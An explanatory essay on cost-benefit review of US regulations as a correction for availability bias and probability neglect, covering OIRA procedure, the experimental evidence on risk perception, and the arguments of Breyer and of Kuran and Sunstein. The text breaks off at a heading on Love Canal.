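# Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Correction for Availability Bias and Probability Neglect

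## What is cost-benefit review, and which errors is it meant to correct?

Cost-benefit analysis is a way of judging a policy by listing its good and bad effects, putting numbers (usually money) on as many as possible, and comparing the totals. Since 1981, US presidents have required federal agencies to do this before they issue a major rule. An office in the White House then checks the result, which is called cost-benefit review.

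The usual defence of cost-benefit analysis is economic. It is meant to catch rules that waste resources by costing more than they are worth. In *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a psychological defence, the cognitive argument, which he thought was better. He argued that governments overreact to vivid dangers and ignore dull ones because officials and voters think that way. Officials should make both mistakes less often if they must first work out how likely a harm is, how many people it would hurt and what prevention would cost. Sunstein later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, under President Obama. Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the Supreme Court, had made a similar argument in the early 1990s. He wanted a group of experts at some distance from politics to set priorities among risks.

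### How the review works

Ronald Reagan began the present system in 1981 with Executive Order 12291. As Chen and Libgober recount in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?* (2023), the order required agencies to choose the least costly of the alternatives they analyzed unless the law forbade it. It also allowed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, to delay a rule indefinitely. Some critics saw the order as a power grab against regulation, but Bill Clinton, a Democrat, kept the essentials when he replaced it in 1993. Under the White House's *Executive Order 12866* (1993), an agency may adopt a rule only upon "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". "Justify" is looser than "exceed", and agencies must also consider effects that are hard to quantify and whether the rule is fair in who benefits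 and who bears the costs. A rule can therefore pass even if the benefits given a dollar value are smaller than the costs.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a part of OMB, does the reviewing. A rule goes through roughly these steps:

1. The agency identifies a problem, drafts a rule, and estimates the costs and benefits of the draft and of the alternatives, which include not regulating at all.
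2. OIRA decides whether the rule is "significant". The best-known test is an effect on the economy of $100 million or more a year, but a rule also qualifies if, for instance, it clashes with another agency's work or raises a new legal question.
3. For a significant rule the agency sends OIRA the text, a statement of need and the assessment of costs and benefits. The Center for Effective Government, a watchdog group, notes that the economically significant rules carry heavier duties: the agency must quantify what it can, analyse reasonable alternatives and explain why it prefers its own plan.
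4. OIRA normally has 90 days, or 45 if it has already seen most of the information, with one extension of 30 days, according to OMB's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, a memo of October 2025. The agency cannot publish until the review ends.
5. The agency publishes the proposal and takes comments from the public, in most cases for at least 60 days. The final version then goes back to OIRA.
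6. After publication the agency and OMB release the documents they exchanged. The agency must also identify the changes it made at OMB's suggestion, as EPA's *Summary of Executive Order 12866* explains. (EPA is the Environmental Protection Agency.)

Agencies follow Circular A-4 in their analysis, an OMB guidance document that covers how to choose alternatives, price benefits and treat uncertainty.

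### What is in force in late 2026

Executive Order 12866 and the 2003 Circular A-4 remain in effect. Joe Biden changed both in 2023, but Donald Trump reversed the changes after returning to office in January 2025. The Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* records that Trump revoked Biden's order on regulatory review. Another order, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directed OMB to withdraw the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version.

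Trump also extended the review to independent agencies, whose heads Congress had protected from dismissal without cause. Order 14215 requires these agencies to send significant rules to OIRA, with the main exception being the Federal Reserve's conduct of monetary policy (Federal Register, 2025). This matters for an argument about fear because the independent agencies include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

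The system is in use. OIRA's public list, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, showed 161 actions awaiting review in May 2026. In November, Speck (2026), in *Leiserson & Bryant*, quoted two writers at the Tax Law Center who want tax and transfer rules exempted from OIRA's requirement. They would have little reason to ask for an exemption if the requirement had lapsed.

Cost-benefit review now has less influence, though. The January 2025 order requires each agency to find ten existing rules to repeal for every new one, and to offset the new rule's costs with the savings. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, object that this in effect replaces a test of benefits against costs with a comparison of costs and cost savings. The October 2025 memo gives OIRA at most 28 days to review a deregulatory action, and 14 for the repeal of a rule that the agency considers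 unlawful on its face. Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues (2026), in *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*, judge that economic analysis is now secondary to legal argument, even though Trump kept the 1993 order. In January 2026 EPA issued a rule on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines without putting any figure on the health benefits. It had quantified such benefits for some thirty years, but now said the estimates were too uncertain. Fraas and his co-authors point out that the resulting analysis compares small sums for business with health benefits that have no numbers attached.

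They acknowledge that earlier presidents of both parties pushed through favoured rules without adequate analysis. OMB's dual role encourages this, because it must assess the economics of a rule while also advancing the president's priorities. OIRA's staff may be experts, but they work for a politician, so OIRA has never been the insulated body that Breyer had in mind.

### Three calculations

The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, imagines people who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of losing $900, which is more than a hundred times the expected loss of 90 cents. This may not be a mistake, because the standard theory allows for people who strongly dislike risk. It is a problem if the same people would also pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of losing $900, because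 they would be paying the same amount even though the probability is a hundred times lower and the expected loss is less than one cent.

To express deaths in dollars, analysts use the *value of a statistical life*, the sum at which they value small reductions in the risk of death. They derive it from what people pay to reduce such risks or accept to bear them, such as the extra wages for dangerous jobs. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and eliminating the risk would save one of them on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The figure applies to small risks spread over many people, which is what most safety rules deal with. Despite its name, it does not measure what a particular person is worth or what someone would pay to escape certain death.

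Often the analyst knows the cost of a rule but has only a poor idea of the benefit. *Break-even analysis* turns the problem round: how large would the benefit, or the reduction in risk, have to be for the policy to cover its cost? Take a rule that costs $500 million a year and guards against an accident that would kill 5,000 people. At $10 million per statistical life, and counting only the deaths, the accident amounts to a loss of $50 billion. The required reduction in its yearly probability is

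$500 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.01, or one percentage point.

The analysis so far does not require knowing the probability of the accident, but someone still has to decide whether a reduction of one percentage point is believable. If the yearly chance was below 1% to begin with, the rule cannot break even, however well it works.

### The errors

People seldom have statistics to hand when they think about a danger, so they rely on rules of thumb, which psychologists call heuristics. The *availability heuristic* is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It is often a decent guide, because common events are easier to remember than rare ones. But when something other than frequency makes an event memorable, such as heavy news coverage, people misjudge how likely it is. This error is called *availability bias*. A lack of recent examples also misleads people into underestimating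 a risk. Sunstein mentions that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if no flood has happened lately.

*Probability neglect* means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while giving little or no weight to how likely it is. Sunstein links it to strong emotion, because frightened people focus on the worst case and stop considering how likely it is. Large differences in probability often still affect people's choices, he writes, but when emotions run high, the effect is far smaller than the standard theory predicts. He makes an exception for situations in which nobody can assign a probability, where focusing on the worst case may be reasonable.

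Availability bias and probability neglect call for different remedies. Someone with availability bias has the wrong probability in mind and would do better with the right one. But people who neglect probability may accept the right number and carry on as before. Sunstein describes people who would not fly in the weeks after a plane crash, although they acknowledged that the risk was exceedingly small. More information is not much use to them, but they might be helped by a procedure that requires the probability to enter the decision, as it does when an analyst multiplies the harm by its probability.

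Errors of this kind can also spread through an *availability cascade*, a self-reinforcing spread of belief in which repetition makes a danger seem more plausible and people hide their doubts. The economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein described this process in 1999. *Debiasing* is any procedure meant to reduce a predictable error of judgment, such as a warning about a bias or a duty to give reasons. On the cognitive argument, cost-benefit review is a form of debiasing applied to a whole government.

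### Panic and neglect

Sunstein expects agencies to regulate small risks too strictly when they come easily to mind and to do too little about large ones that don't. Probability neglect can also cause too little concern as well as too much, since people who ignore the odds may treat a risk as nonexistent when it is far from trivial over a lifetime.

Two hypothetical rules each cost $200 million a year. The first halves the risk of a spectacular accident that would kill 300 people and has a 1% chance of happening in any year. It therefore saves an average of 1.5 lives a year, worth $15 million at the value used above. The second reduces an indoor pollutant that kills people one at a time, years after they breathed it in. It saves 60 lives a year, worth $600 million. After a spectacular accident, the public will probably demand the first rule, while few people will ever have heard of the second.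 Cost-benefit analysis supports only the second rule, whose benefits exceed its costs by $400 million a year.

So the cognitive argument is not an argument for less regulation, although Reagan's order had that reputation. Fraas and colleagues recall that some of the order's early supporters did want to use it against the regulatory state. The cognitive argument also does not support a procedure that considers only costs. A ten-for-one rule may well stop an expensive overreaction, but it does not help with the pollutant because it does not count the 60 lives.

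Even the full procedure handles the two errors unequally. Review begins when an agency submits a draft, and an agency may never draft a rule for a danger that frightens nobody. The 1993 White House order partly addresses this. Agencies must consider the degree and nature of the risks in their jurisdiction when setting priorities, and their yearly plans must include, where applicable, a comparison of the risk behind each planned rule with other risks in their jurisdiction. But the order only requires agencies to consider and report these risks. OIRA can delay a draft it finds inadequate, but the order gives it no comparable power over an agency that drafts nothing.

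## How well do experiments show that people misjudge vivid and unlikely dangers?

The cognitive argument starts from the claims that people judge how common a danger is by the cases they can recall, and that strong feeling makes them less attentive to probability. Psychologists have tested both claims since the 1970s, mostly on students. They have good evidence that memory distorts judgments of frequency, but less evidence that news coverage causes distorted judgments of danger. They also have good evidence that people respond too weakly to differences between small probabilities. It is less certain that vividness makes this much worse, and Sunstein's own experiments are among the weaker ones.

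### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman's *Availability* (1973) introduced the heuristic with ten studies, none of which concerned danger. In one, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people try to think of examples, and words that begin with K come to mind much more easily than words with K in third place. In one version, offering money for accurate answers had no effect.

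The choice of letters weakens this result. Only eight consonants are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, and the study used five of those eight. Someone who had correctly noticed that most consonants are more common at the start of words would have got all five wrong without searching their memory for examples.

Another study avoids this problem. People listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Some listeners wrote down as many names as they could, and on average they remembered 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the less famous ones. Another 99 listeners had to say whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. So how easily people remember things does affect how common they think those things are. But the right answer was 20 against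 19, so the result is little guide to how badly people would misjudge two dangers if one killed a hundred times as many people as the other.

In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. Their estimates were too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. People also tended to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and to underestimate deaths from undramatic ones, such as diabetes and asthma.

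Only the contrast between dramatic and quiet causes of death is good evidence for availability bias. People would overestimate deaths from rare causes such as botulism and underestimate deaths from common ones such as heart disease even if they had no bias towards memorable deaths, because people who are unsure of a number tend to guess near the middle.

In *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) tested four ways people might judge which of two risks kills more people a year against people's actual answers. Two fit best, and about equally well. In one, people recall actual cases. In the other, called regressed frequency, people have a fairly good sense of how often things happen, but their estimates shift towards the average. Because these different processes fit the answers about equally well, a wrong estimate of a death rate is not, by itself, proof of availability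 bias.

A later study, *How do people judge risks*, found evidence that people rely on recall, but this only partly supports the cognitive argument. People's answers best matched the number of cases they knew of in their own social circle, and cases from the media played a negligible role. Personal experience was also a good guide to the true frequencies. This casts some doubt on the idea that television and newspapers cause most of the error. It may matter less for dangers such as nuclear accidents, since hardly anyone knows a victim and people hear of them only through the news.

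### Shocks, arsenic and nuclear waste

People respond weakly to differences between small probabilities, even when nothing frightening is involved. Sunstein describes a study in which Howard Kunreuther and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for insurance. The average was about the same for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of the risks, so this may just mean that people don't know how to interpret such a number on its own. But the effect also appears when people see several probabilities together. In a British survey about serious road injuries, people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, although standard theory predicts they would pay roughly three times as much.

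Sunstein goes further and thinks that strong emotion makes the insensitivity much worse. His main evidence is an experiment in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001). They asked some people what they would pay to avoid an imagined experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Others imagined a chance of losing $20 instead. The median payment to avoid losing $20 rose from $1 at a 1% chance to $18 at 99%, while the median payment to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

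If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents to someone who goes by expected value. People offered $7, about seventy times that. They also overpaid to avoid a small chance of losing money, but by much less, offering $1 when the expected loss was 20 cents.

Sunstein then asked a question closer to regulation: what was the most that 83 law students at the University of Chicago would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water? He randomly divided them into four groups. The risk was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and the question either just mentioned cancer or added that it was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) reports a repeat with 67 students at Harvard. The table gives the mean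 payment in each group, with the median in brackets.

| University and risk | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 ($25) | $133 ($100) |
| Chicago, 1 in 100,000 | $194 ($100) | $241 ($100) |
| Harvard, 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 ($25) | $211 ($200) |
| Harvard, 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |

The Chicago students clearly paid too little attention to the size of the risk. Taking both descriptions together, a risk ten times as large roughly doubled the mean payment, and this increase was statistically significant. (The answer sheet exaggerates the problem somewhat. Its highest option was "$800 or more", so a student who valued removing the smaller risk at $100 could not have entered $1,000 for the larger one.)

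But the study was meant to test whether gruesome wording makes people less sensitive to probability, and the Chicago result is weak evidence that it does. Sunstein points out that the larger risk raised payments by 173% with the plain wording and by only 81% with the gruesome wording, but he acknowledges that the difference was not significant. In dollars, the increases were similar, at $123 with the plain wording and $108 with the gruesome wording. The students may have just added about $50 for a nastier disease, which would not be probability neglect.

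The Harvard figures fit the theory much better. The mean payment was $182 higher for the larger risk with the plain wording, but only $39 higher with the gruesome wording. But each group had 13 to 20 students, so one student switching from $0 to $800 could move a mean by $40 or more. Zeckhauser and Sunstein also write that students who read the gruesome description would pay more to remove the smaller risk than the larger one. This is true of the medians but not the means, and they acknowledge that the difference was far from significant. In a footnote, they mention their own version of the shock experiment, in which people offered about as much to avoid a 1% chance of a shock as a certain one.

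In a 1998 study that Sunstein recounts, Peter Sandman and colleagues compared people's responses to two real hazards. Some people read about radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to cause outrage, and others about radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements and causes little outrage. People responded the same way to a nuclear waste risk of 1 in 100,000 as to one of 1 in a million. They felt far more threatened by nuclear waste than by radon when the risks were identical, and outrage had about as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Adding comparisons with normal levels of risk reduced the effect of outrage, but only to about that of a 2,000-fold difference.

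### Do people ignore the probability or distort it?

Rottenstreich and Hsee did not conclude that people ignore probability. They worked within prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. On this theory people do take probability into account, but they replace it with a distorted "decision weight" that is too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. Rottenstreich and Hsee suggested that the distortion is worse when an outcome arouses strong feeling. A common formula for the weight is

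weight = δp^γ ÷ (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

where p is the true probability. The number γ measures how strongly a person responds to differences in probability, and δ measures how heavily they weigh risks in general. If both are 1, the weight is just the probability. If γ is almost 0, every probability between 0 and 1 gets nearly the same weight, which amounts to probability neglect. So the two accounts are less far apart than they sound, and the dispute is largely about how low γ goes and for how many people.

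In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014), students first said how much they would pay to avoid each of twelve side effects of a medicine, such as fever or insomnia. They then chose between pairs of drugs that carried different chances of these side effects. They also made the same choices with each side effect replaced by a loss of the amount of money they had named for it.

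Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 francs to avoid insomnia. Drug A has a 15% chance of causing fever, and drug B has a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected loss is 3 francs with A and 2.50 francs with B, so a student who goes by expected value chooses B. A student who ignores the probabilities chooses A, because fever is the milder of the two. This second approach is *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. (Psychologists often call it minimax.)

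In the largest of the three studies, with 96 students, expected value best described the choices of 73% of them when money was at stake, but only 20% when side effects were. The share best described by maximin rose from 21% to 76%. The students had to click on boxes to see the probabilities and outcomes. With money, they opened both kinds equally often. With side effects, they opened the probability boxes less often than the outcome boxes, but still four times per problem on average, which suggests they weren't simply ignoring the probabilities.

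Maximin can easily describe choices better than expected value does, since hardly anyone follows expected value exactly. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, therefore compared maximin with prospect theory and gave each of 82 students many more problems. When the outcomes were money, prospect theory best described 95% of the students in the main comparison. When the outcomes were side effects, maximin best described 31%, prospect theory best described 29%, and neither rule described the other 40%. A minority of people therefore seem to literally neglect probability, at least with medicines.

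Distortion can have much the same effect, though. With the average values of γ and δ that Suter and colleagues estimated, a 1% chance of losing money counts about 15% as much as a certain loss, and a 10% chance counts 37% as much. For side effects the figures are 54% and 73%. Making a side effect ten times as likely thus increases its weight by only about a third. (These are averages, and the students varied a lot.)

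One objection is that people can multiply a probability by a sum of money but not by a fever. If so, the experiments would be measuring the effect of an awkward format, not of feeling. Suter and colleagues tested this by showing half of the students each side effect alongside the price they had put on it themselves. This made no significant difference to their choices.

Whether people give small probabilities too much weight or ignore them may not matter much for the cognitive argument, because an analyst who multiplies each harm by its actual probability corrects either error. The difference matters more for talking to the public. Pachur and colleagues point out that drawing attention away from small probabilities could help if people give them too much weight, while making probabilities more prominent would help if people ignore them.

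### Which findings have held up?

No large direct replication has clearly supported or contradicted the original shock experiment, but another experiment from the same paper failed to replicate. Rottenstreich and Hsee asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, and when there was only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated published psychology experiments with large samples, gave 7,218 people the same choice. The kiss was chosen by 51% when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction to the original. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only recorded replication of the paper and classes it as a failure.

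That failure does not refute the shock result, because a kiss is a pleasant prospect and the cognitive argument is about fear. But it is a good reason not to rely heavily on the famous $7 and $10 figures. The broader claim, that feeling reduces sensitivity to numbers, has held up better. Pachur and colleagues found the gap between side effects and money in two samples, and a similar but smaller gap with hotel amenities, which are also pleasant. *Feeling the numbers (2014)* reports weaker responses to probability for emotional outcomes than for unemotional ones of the same money value. In a related experiment on amounts instead of probabilities, people offered music books were less sensitive to monetary value than people offered cash. According to FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, a 2021 replication had mixed results overall but supported this finding, with an effect about half the original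 size.

Feelings also affect what people believe about a technology. People who learn that a technology is riskier tend to judge it less useful, even when they have heard nothing about its uses. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues confirmed this in two large studies reported in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*. In debates over regulation, people who fear a technology may therefore underestimate the benefits lost under a ban.

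### Why people also ignore rare events

In the experiments on probability neglect, researchers told people the odds. Outside the laboratory, people often have to learn from what happens to them, and then they tend to make the opposite mistake. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared two groups choosing between gambles. One group read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other learned about them by pressing buttons and seeing what came up, before making a choice that counted. People who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they really were, while those who sampled chose as if rare outcomes were less likely.

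Part of the reason is arithmetic. If an outcome has a 10% chance of appearing on each press, someone who presses seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing it (0.9 to the power of 7). The same applies to real disasters. Suppose a local flood has a 1% chance in any year, and people in many different places have each lived beside a river for 30 years. About 74% of them will never have seen a flood, and if they judge only by experience, they will think there is no risk. The rest will have seen at least one and, judging the same way, will put the yearly risk at 3% or more, which is over three times too high.

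So the two findings are compatible. People give too much weight to an unlikely danger when someone describes it to them or when it has just happened, and too little when it has been absent for a long time. Sunstein notes, for example, that the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake and then falls steadily as memories fade. When a harm has never happened, people have no experience to draw on, so whether they worry depends on whether someone has described it vividly.

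Describing a risk does not always alarm people either. Some people treat any risk below a certain level as zero and will pay nothing to insure against it, but will pay far more than the expected loss to insure against a risk just above that level. In one study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, that adds up to 1%. It seems that people can find a small number too reassuring if nobody adds up the risk for them.

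### From students to regulators

Almost all the payments in these experiments were hypothetical. People may be more careful with real money, and market prices can reflect risks more accurately than individuals judge them. Sunstein cites evidence that dangerous jobs pay more and that car prices reflect differences in safety. He also mentions an unpublished study in which frequent flyers were less willing than other people to accept extra cost and delay to reduce a small risk of a plane crash. Frequent flyers would face the delays repeatedly, so they had a reason to consider whether the precaution was worth it. Regulators also deal with trade-offs repeatedly, which might make them less prone to probability neglect than a student who answers one question about arsenic.

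A mistake that hardly matters to an individual can matter a great deal to a regulator. Sunstein's example is a risk of 1 in 500,000, which a busy person may sensibly treat as zero. If 200 million people face it, the expected number of victims is 400.

The Chicago students' answers also raise a problem for analysts. The value of a statistical life is stable only if payments rise roughly in proportion to the risk, and the students' payments rose much less than that. With the plain description, $71 to remove a risk of 1 in a million implies a value of $71 million per case of cancer prevented, whereas $194 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 implies $19 million. The gruesome description raises the $71 million to $133 million. An analyst who used values from such a survey would build the public's insensitivity to probability into the cost-benefit analysis meant to correct it. Values based on wages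 avoid the hypothetical question, but they depend on workers having some idea of how dangerous their jobs are.

None of these experiments tested officials who were deciding on a rule, with statistics in front of them and colleagues to check their work. Expertise does not reliably remove errors of memory. Tversky and Kahneman mention six editors of a student publication who wrongly thought that more words in their own writing began with "re" than ended with it. But their guesses about letters are weak evidence about an agency with a staff of statisticians. The experiments make it plausible that voters will demand too much protection from some dangers and too little from others. An agency that gives voters what they ask for could then make the same mistakes even if none of its officials were biased.

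## How does public fear reach regulators, according to Breyer, Kuran and Sunstein?

Public fear reaches the agencies mainly through Congress, according to Breyer's book *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). Frightened voters demand action, Congress passes strict laws, and the agencies have to carry them out. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Kuran and Sunstein studied an earlier step, how millions of people come to fear the same thing at the same time. Both works rely on a few striking examples, and critics have disputed most of them.

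### Breyer's three faults

Breyer thought the system led sensible, well-meaning regulators into three faults, which he called tunnel vision, random agenda selection and inconsistency.

*Tunnel vision* means pursuing a goal so far that the last bit of progress does more harm than good. Breyer's main example was a case from his own court about a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire that was already mostly clean. One company was fighting over the $9.3 million cost of burning the remaining contaminated soil. With the burning, children could safely eat small amounts of dirt from the site on 245 days a year instead of 70. But the site was a swamp where no children played and nobody was likely to build. A review of the book, Zubler's *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1994), adds that more than half of the volatile chemicals would have evaporated by 2000 anyway.

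*Random agenda selection* means that an agency's priorities depend more on publicity and politics than on the size of a risk. Breyer pointed out that people worried a great deal about factories polluting rivers and very little about radon, while experts at EPA ranked radon as the greater risk.

*Inconsistency* means that agencies spend very different amounts to save a life and overlook the risks that their own rules create. A rule on fires in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 per life saved, while a rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion. Breyer also described a rule on sewage that would save one life every five years but encourage cities to burn the waste, which would cause two extra cancer deaths a year, or ten for every death prevented.

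The dirt-eating children became the book's best-known example. Flatt, in *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, another review with the same title, finds the example less absurd than it sounds. Everyone swallows some soil, for instance from unwashed hands. Children often return to the same place to play, and a swamp may even attract them. If children used the site, they might well be there on more than 70 days a year. Flatt argues only that Breyer never showed that children would stay away, not that the cleanup was worth the money.

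In a break-even analysis that values a statistical life at $10 million and counts only deaths, the cleanup would have to prevent about one death to cover its cost. That seems unlikely at a swamp that children might visit someday. Breyer was therefore probably right about this case, though we can't tell from one lawsuit how common such cases are.

### The vicious circle and the proposed cure

The circle in Breyer's title connects the public, Congress and scientific uncertainty. People misjudge small risks, and Breyer had little hope of teaching them to do better. Members of Congress respond to their voters with strict laws on whatever danger is in the news. Agencies then have to set limits on chemicals they can't test on people for decades, so they extrapolate from animal tests, using assumptions that no one can prove. The limits look arbitrary, which lets interest groups argue, with some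 plausibility, that they are too weak. The public becomes more worried and less trusting, and the pressure on Congress and the agencies grows.

Courts can add to the problem. In *From Technocrat to Democrat*, Sunstein (2014) recalls a 1970s essay in which Breyer objected to judges delaying nuclear power plants. The delays made utilities more likely to build coal plants, which by one comparison would cause seven to twelve times as many deaths as nuclear plants.

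Breyer wanted to break the circle at the agencies. He proposed a new career path in which selected civil servants would work in several agencies and learn how each one handles risk. Some would then join a small central group with authority to set priorities for the whole government and shift resources from small risks to large ones. The group would resemble OIRA, but with more scientists, more power and more distance from politics. Breyer expected no quick results, but he hoped the group would slowly earn the public's trust by doing its job well, as he thought the military had.

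Breyer argued in his book that a central group would make democratic control easier. It would replace many scattered decisions with a few policy choices and publish the criteria behind them, so that Congress and the public could see what the government was doing and object. When Breyer came before the Senate as a Supreme Court nominee in 1994, Joseph Biden, who chaired the hearings, called him "presumptuous and elitist". The consumer group Public Citizen also attacked the plan.

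Zubler largely accepts this defence but thinks Breyer was too quick to let experts decide. People differ in how much risk they will accept, so giving them information and letting them choose is sometimes better. Zubler cites evidence that workers judge the dangers of their own jobs fairly accurately. This evidence counts against Breyer's low opinion of the public, although it may not apply to toxic waste, since people have much less experience of it.

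### The figures behind the diagnosis

Two tables made the diagnosis famous. The older one lists what different rules cost per death prevented. John Morrall, an economist at OMB, published the original in 1986 and concluded that about half of the 44 rules he reviewed cost too much. In the later version that Sunstein printed in *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the cost runs from $0.1 million to $5.7 trillion per death prevented. The highest figure is for a rule on waste from wood preservatives. It is a ratio, not the total anyone would have spent. A rule that costs $5.7 million a year and prevents one death every million years would produce it.

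The other table compares how the public and EPA's experts ranked environmental risks in the late 1980s. The public put hazardous waste sites first, above pesticides, indoor air pollution and the thinning of the ozone layer. The experts rated waste sites medium to low and radon high, though radon came near the bottom of the public's list. Some of the most expensive rules in the first table dealt with the kind of waste the public feared most.

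In 1998 the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling raised two serious objections to the cost table. First, many of the rules in it had never taken effect. If an agency considered a very expensive rule and then dropped it, that is a sign that the system worked. Second, discounting drove many of the figures. Morrall had discounted the value of preventing a death by 10% for each year of delay. At that rate, a death prevented 40 years from now counts as 1/45 of a death prevented today, which makes a rule look 45 times as expensive. Because cancer often takes decades to develop, discounting raises the apparent cost of rules on carcinogens far more than that of rules on accidents.

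Sunstein replied that readers should treat the table with caution, but that differences this large still suggest that spending is badly distributed. Some arithmetic supports him. The hazardous waste rule in Breyer's comparison cost 42,000 times as much per life as the rule on cabin fires. Even if the hazardous waste figure reflected 40 years of discounting at 10%, it would still be more than 900 times as high without the discounting. But this doesn't answer the point about rules that never took effect. If agencies tend to reject the worst proposals, the table exaggerates actual government waste.

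The table also counts only deaths. Driesen (2001), in *Getting Our Priorities Straight*, objects that Breyer ignored illness and damage to nature, which are among the main reasons for controlling pollution. A rule may have a high cost per death prevented because it also serves other purposes.

Driesen also doubts that such figures reveal anything about priorities. An agency may have good priorities and still fail, as when EPA tried to ban asbestos and a court overturned the ban. He adds that the law already contains ways of ranking risks, such as the requirement that EPA list hazardous waste sites by the danger they pose. But that list only ranks waste sites against each other, and Breyer complained that nobody compared waste sites with radon.

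Driesen's history of air pollution is a more awkward case for Breyer. EPA regulated only seven hazardous air pollutants in about twenty years, partly because it lacked data on their effects. In 1990 Congress named 189 pollutants itself and told EPA to regulate most of them. This history suggests that experts may do very little about a danger until politicians force them to act, though Breyer could call the 1990 law crude lawmaking by an impatient Congress.

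### How a fear spreads

Breyer largely took the public's misjudgments as given, while Kuran and Sunstein asked why so many people make the same one. Their explanation is the availability cascade, which usually combines two processes. In an *informational cascade*, people who know little about a danger adopt the beliefs that others seem to hold. In a *reputational cascade*, people express the common view because they want approval or fear blame, whatever they privately think.

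They illustrate the informational kind with five people called Ames, Barr, Cotton, Douglas and Entin. Suppose they are neighbours wondering about an old waste dump, which is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Each has one private clue, such as an odd smell or a chat with a chemist, that is right two times in three. They speak in turn, and each hears all the earlier speakers.

1. Ames's clue points to danger, so he says that the dump is dangerous.
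2. Barr's clue also points to danger, so she agrees.
3. Cotton's clue points to safety. But he can tell that Ames and Barr both had clues pointing to danger. His own clue cancels out one of them, which leaves the odds at 2 to 1 in favour of danger, so he agrees too.
4. Douglas realises that Cotton would have agreed whatever his clue was, so she learns nothing from him. She is in the same position as Cotton was and agrees even if her own clue points to safety.
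5. Entin does the same, and so does everyone after him.

All five reasoned correctly. But if the dump is safe, the whole town still has a 1 in 5 chance of ending up calling it dangerous, however many people live there. The first two speakers both have misleading clues with probability 1/9 and both have correct ones with probability 4/9. If they disagree, their clues cancel out and the next two start afresh. If 101 residents voted without hearing each other, the chance of a wrong majority would be less than 1 in 1,000.

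This kind of agreement is easily overturned because it rests on only two clues. Suppose the town learns that a test that is right nine times in ten has found the dump safe. The odds become 9 to 4 in favour of safety, and people who reason this way should change their minds. Real people are less careful and may treat five people saying the same thing as five separate pieces of evidence. The more often they hear a claim, the more easily it comes to mind and the truer it seems.

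The reputational process can also keep the test result from coming out. Suppose Cotton has seen it but doesn't want to seem callous towards worried parents, so he says he is alarmed too. Douglas can't tell that he is pretending and counts him as another believer. Kuran and Sunstein think officials often behave like Cotton. An official who thinks a spill is harmless may still express concern in case the public later decides otherwise. As some doubters fall silent, the others hear fewer people who agree with them and begin to wonder whether they have missed something.

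Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades on purpose *availability entrepreneurs*. They choose a vivid incident, publicise it and compare new dangers to it, for example by warning of "another Three Mile Island". Many believe what they say. Businesses do this too, as when companies that want limits on lawsuits publicise a few enormous damages awards. A cascade can also make people ignore a real danger, because those who raise it look foolish. In the 1970s, for example, few people thought second-hand smoke was harmful, and those who asked smokers to move risked an angry or condescending reply.

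### Love Canal

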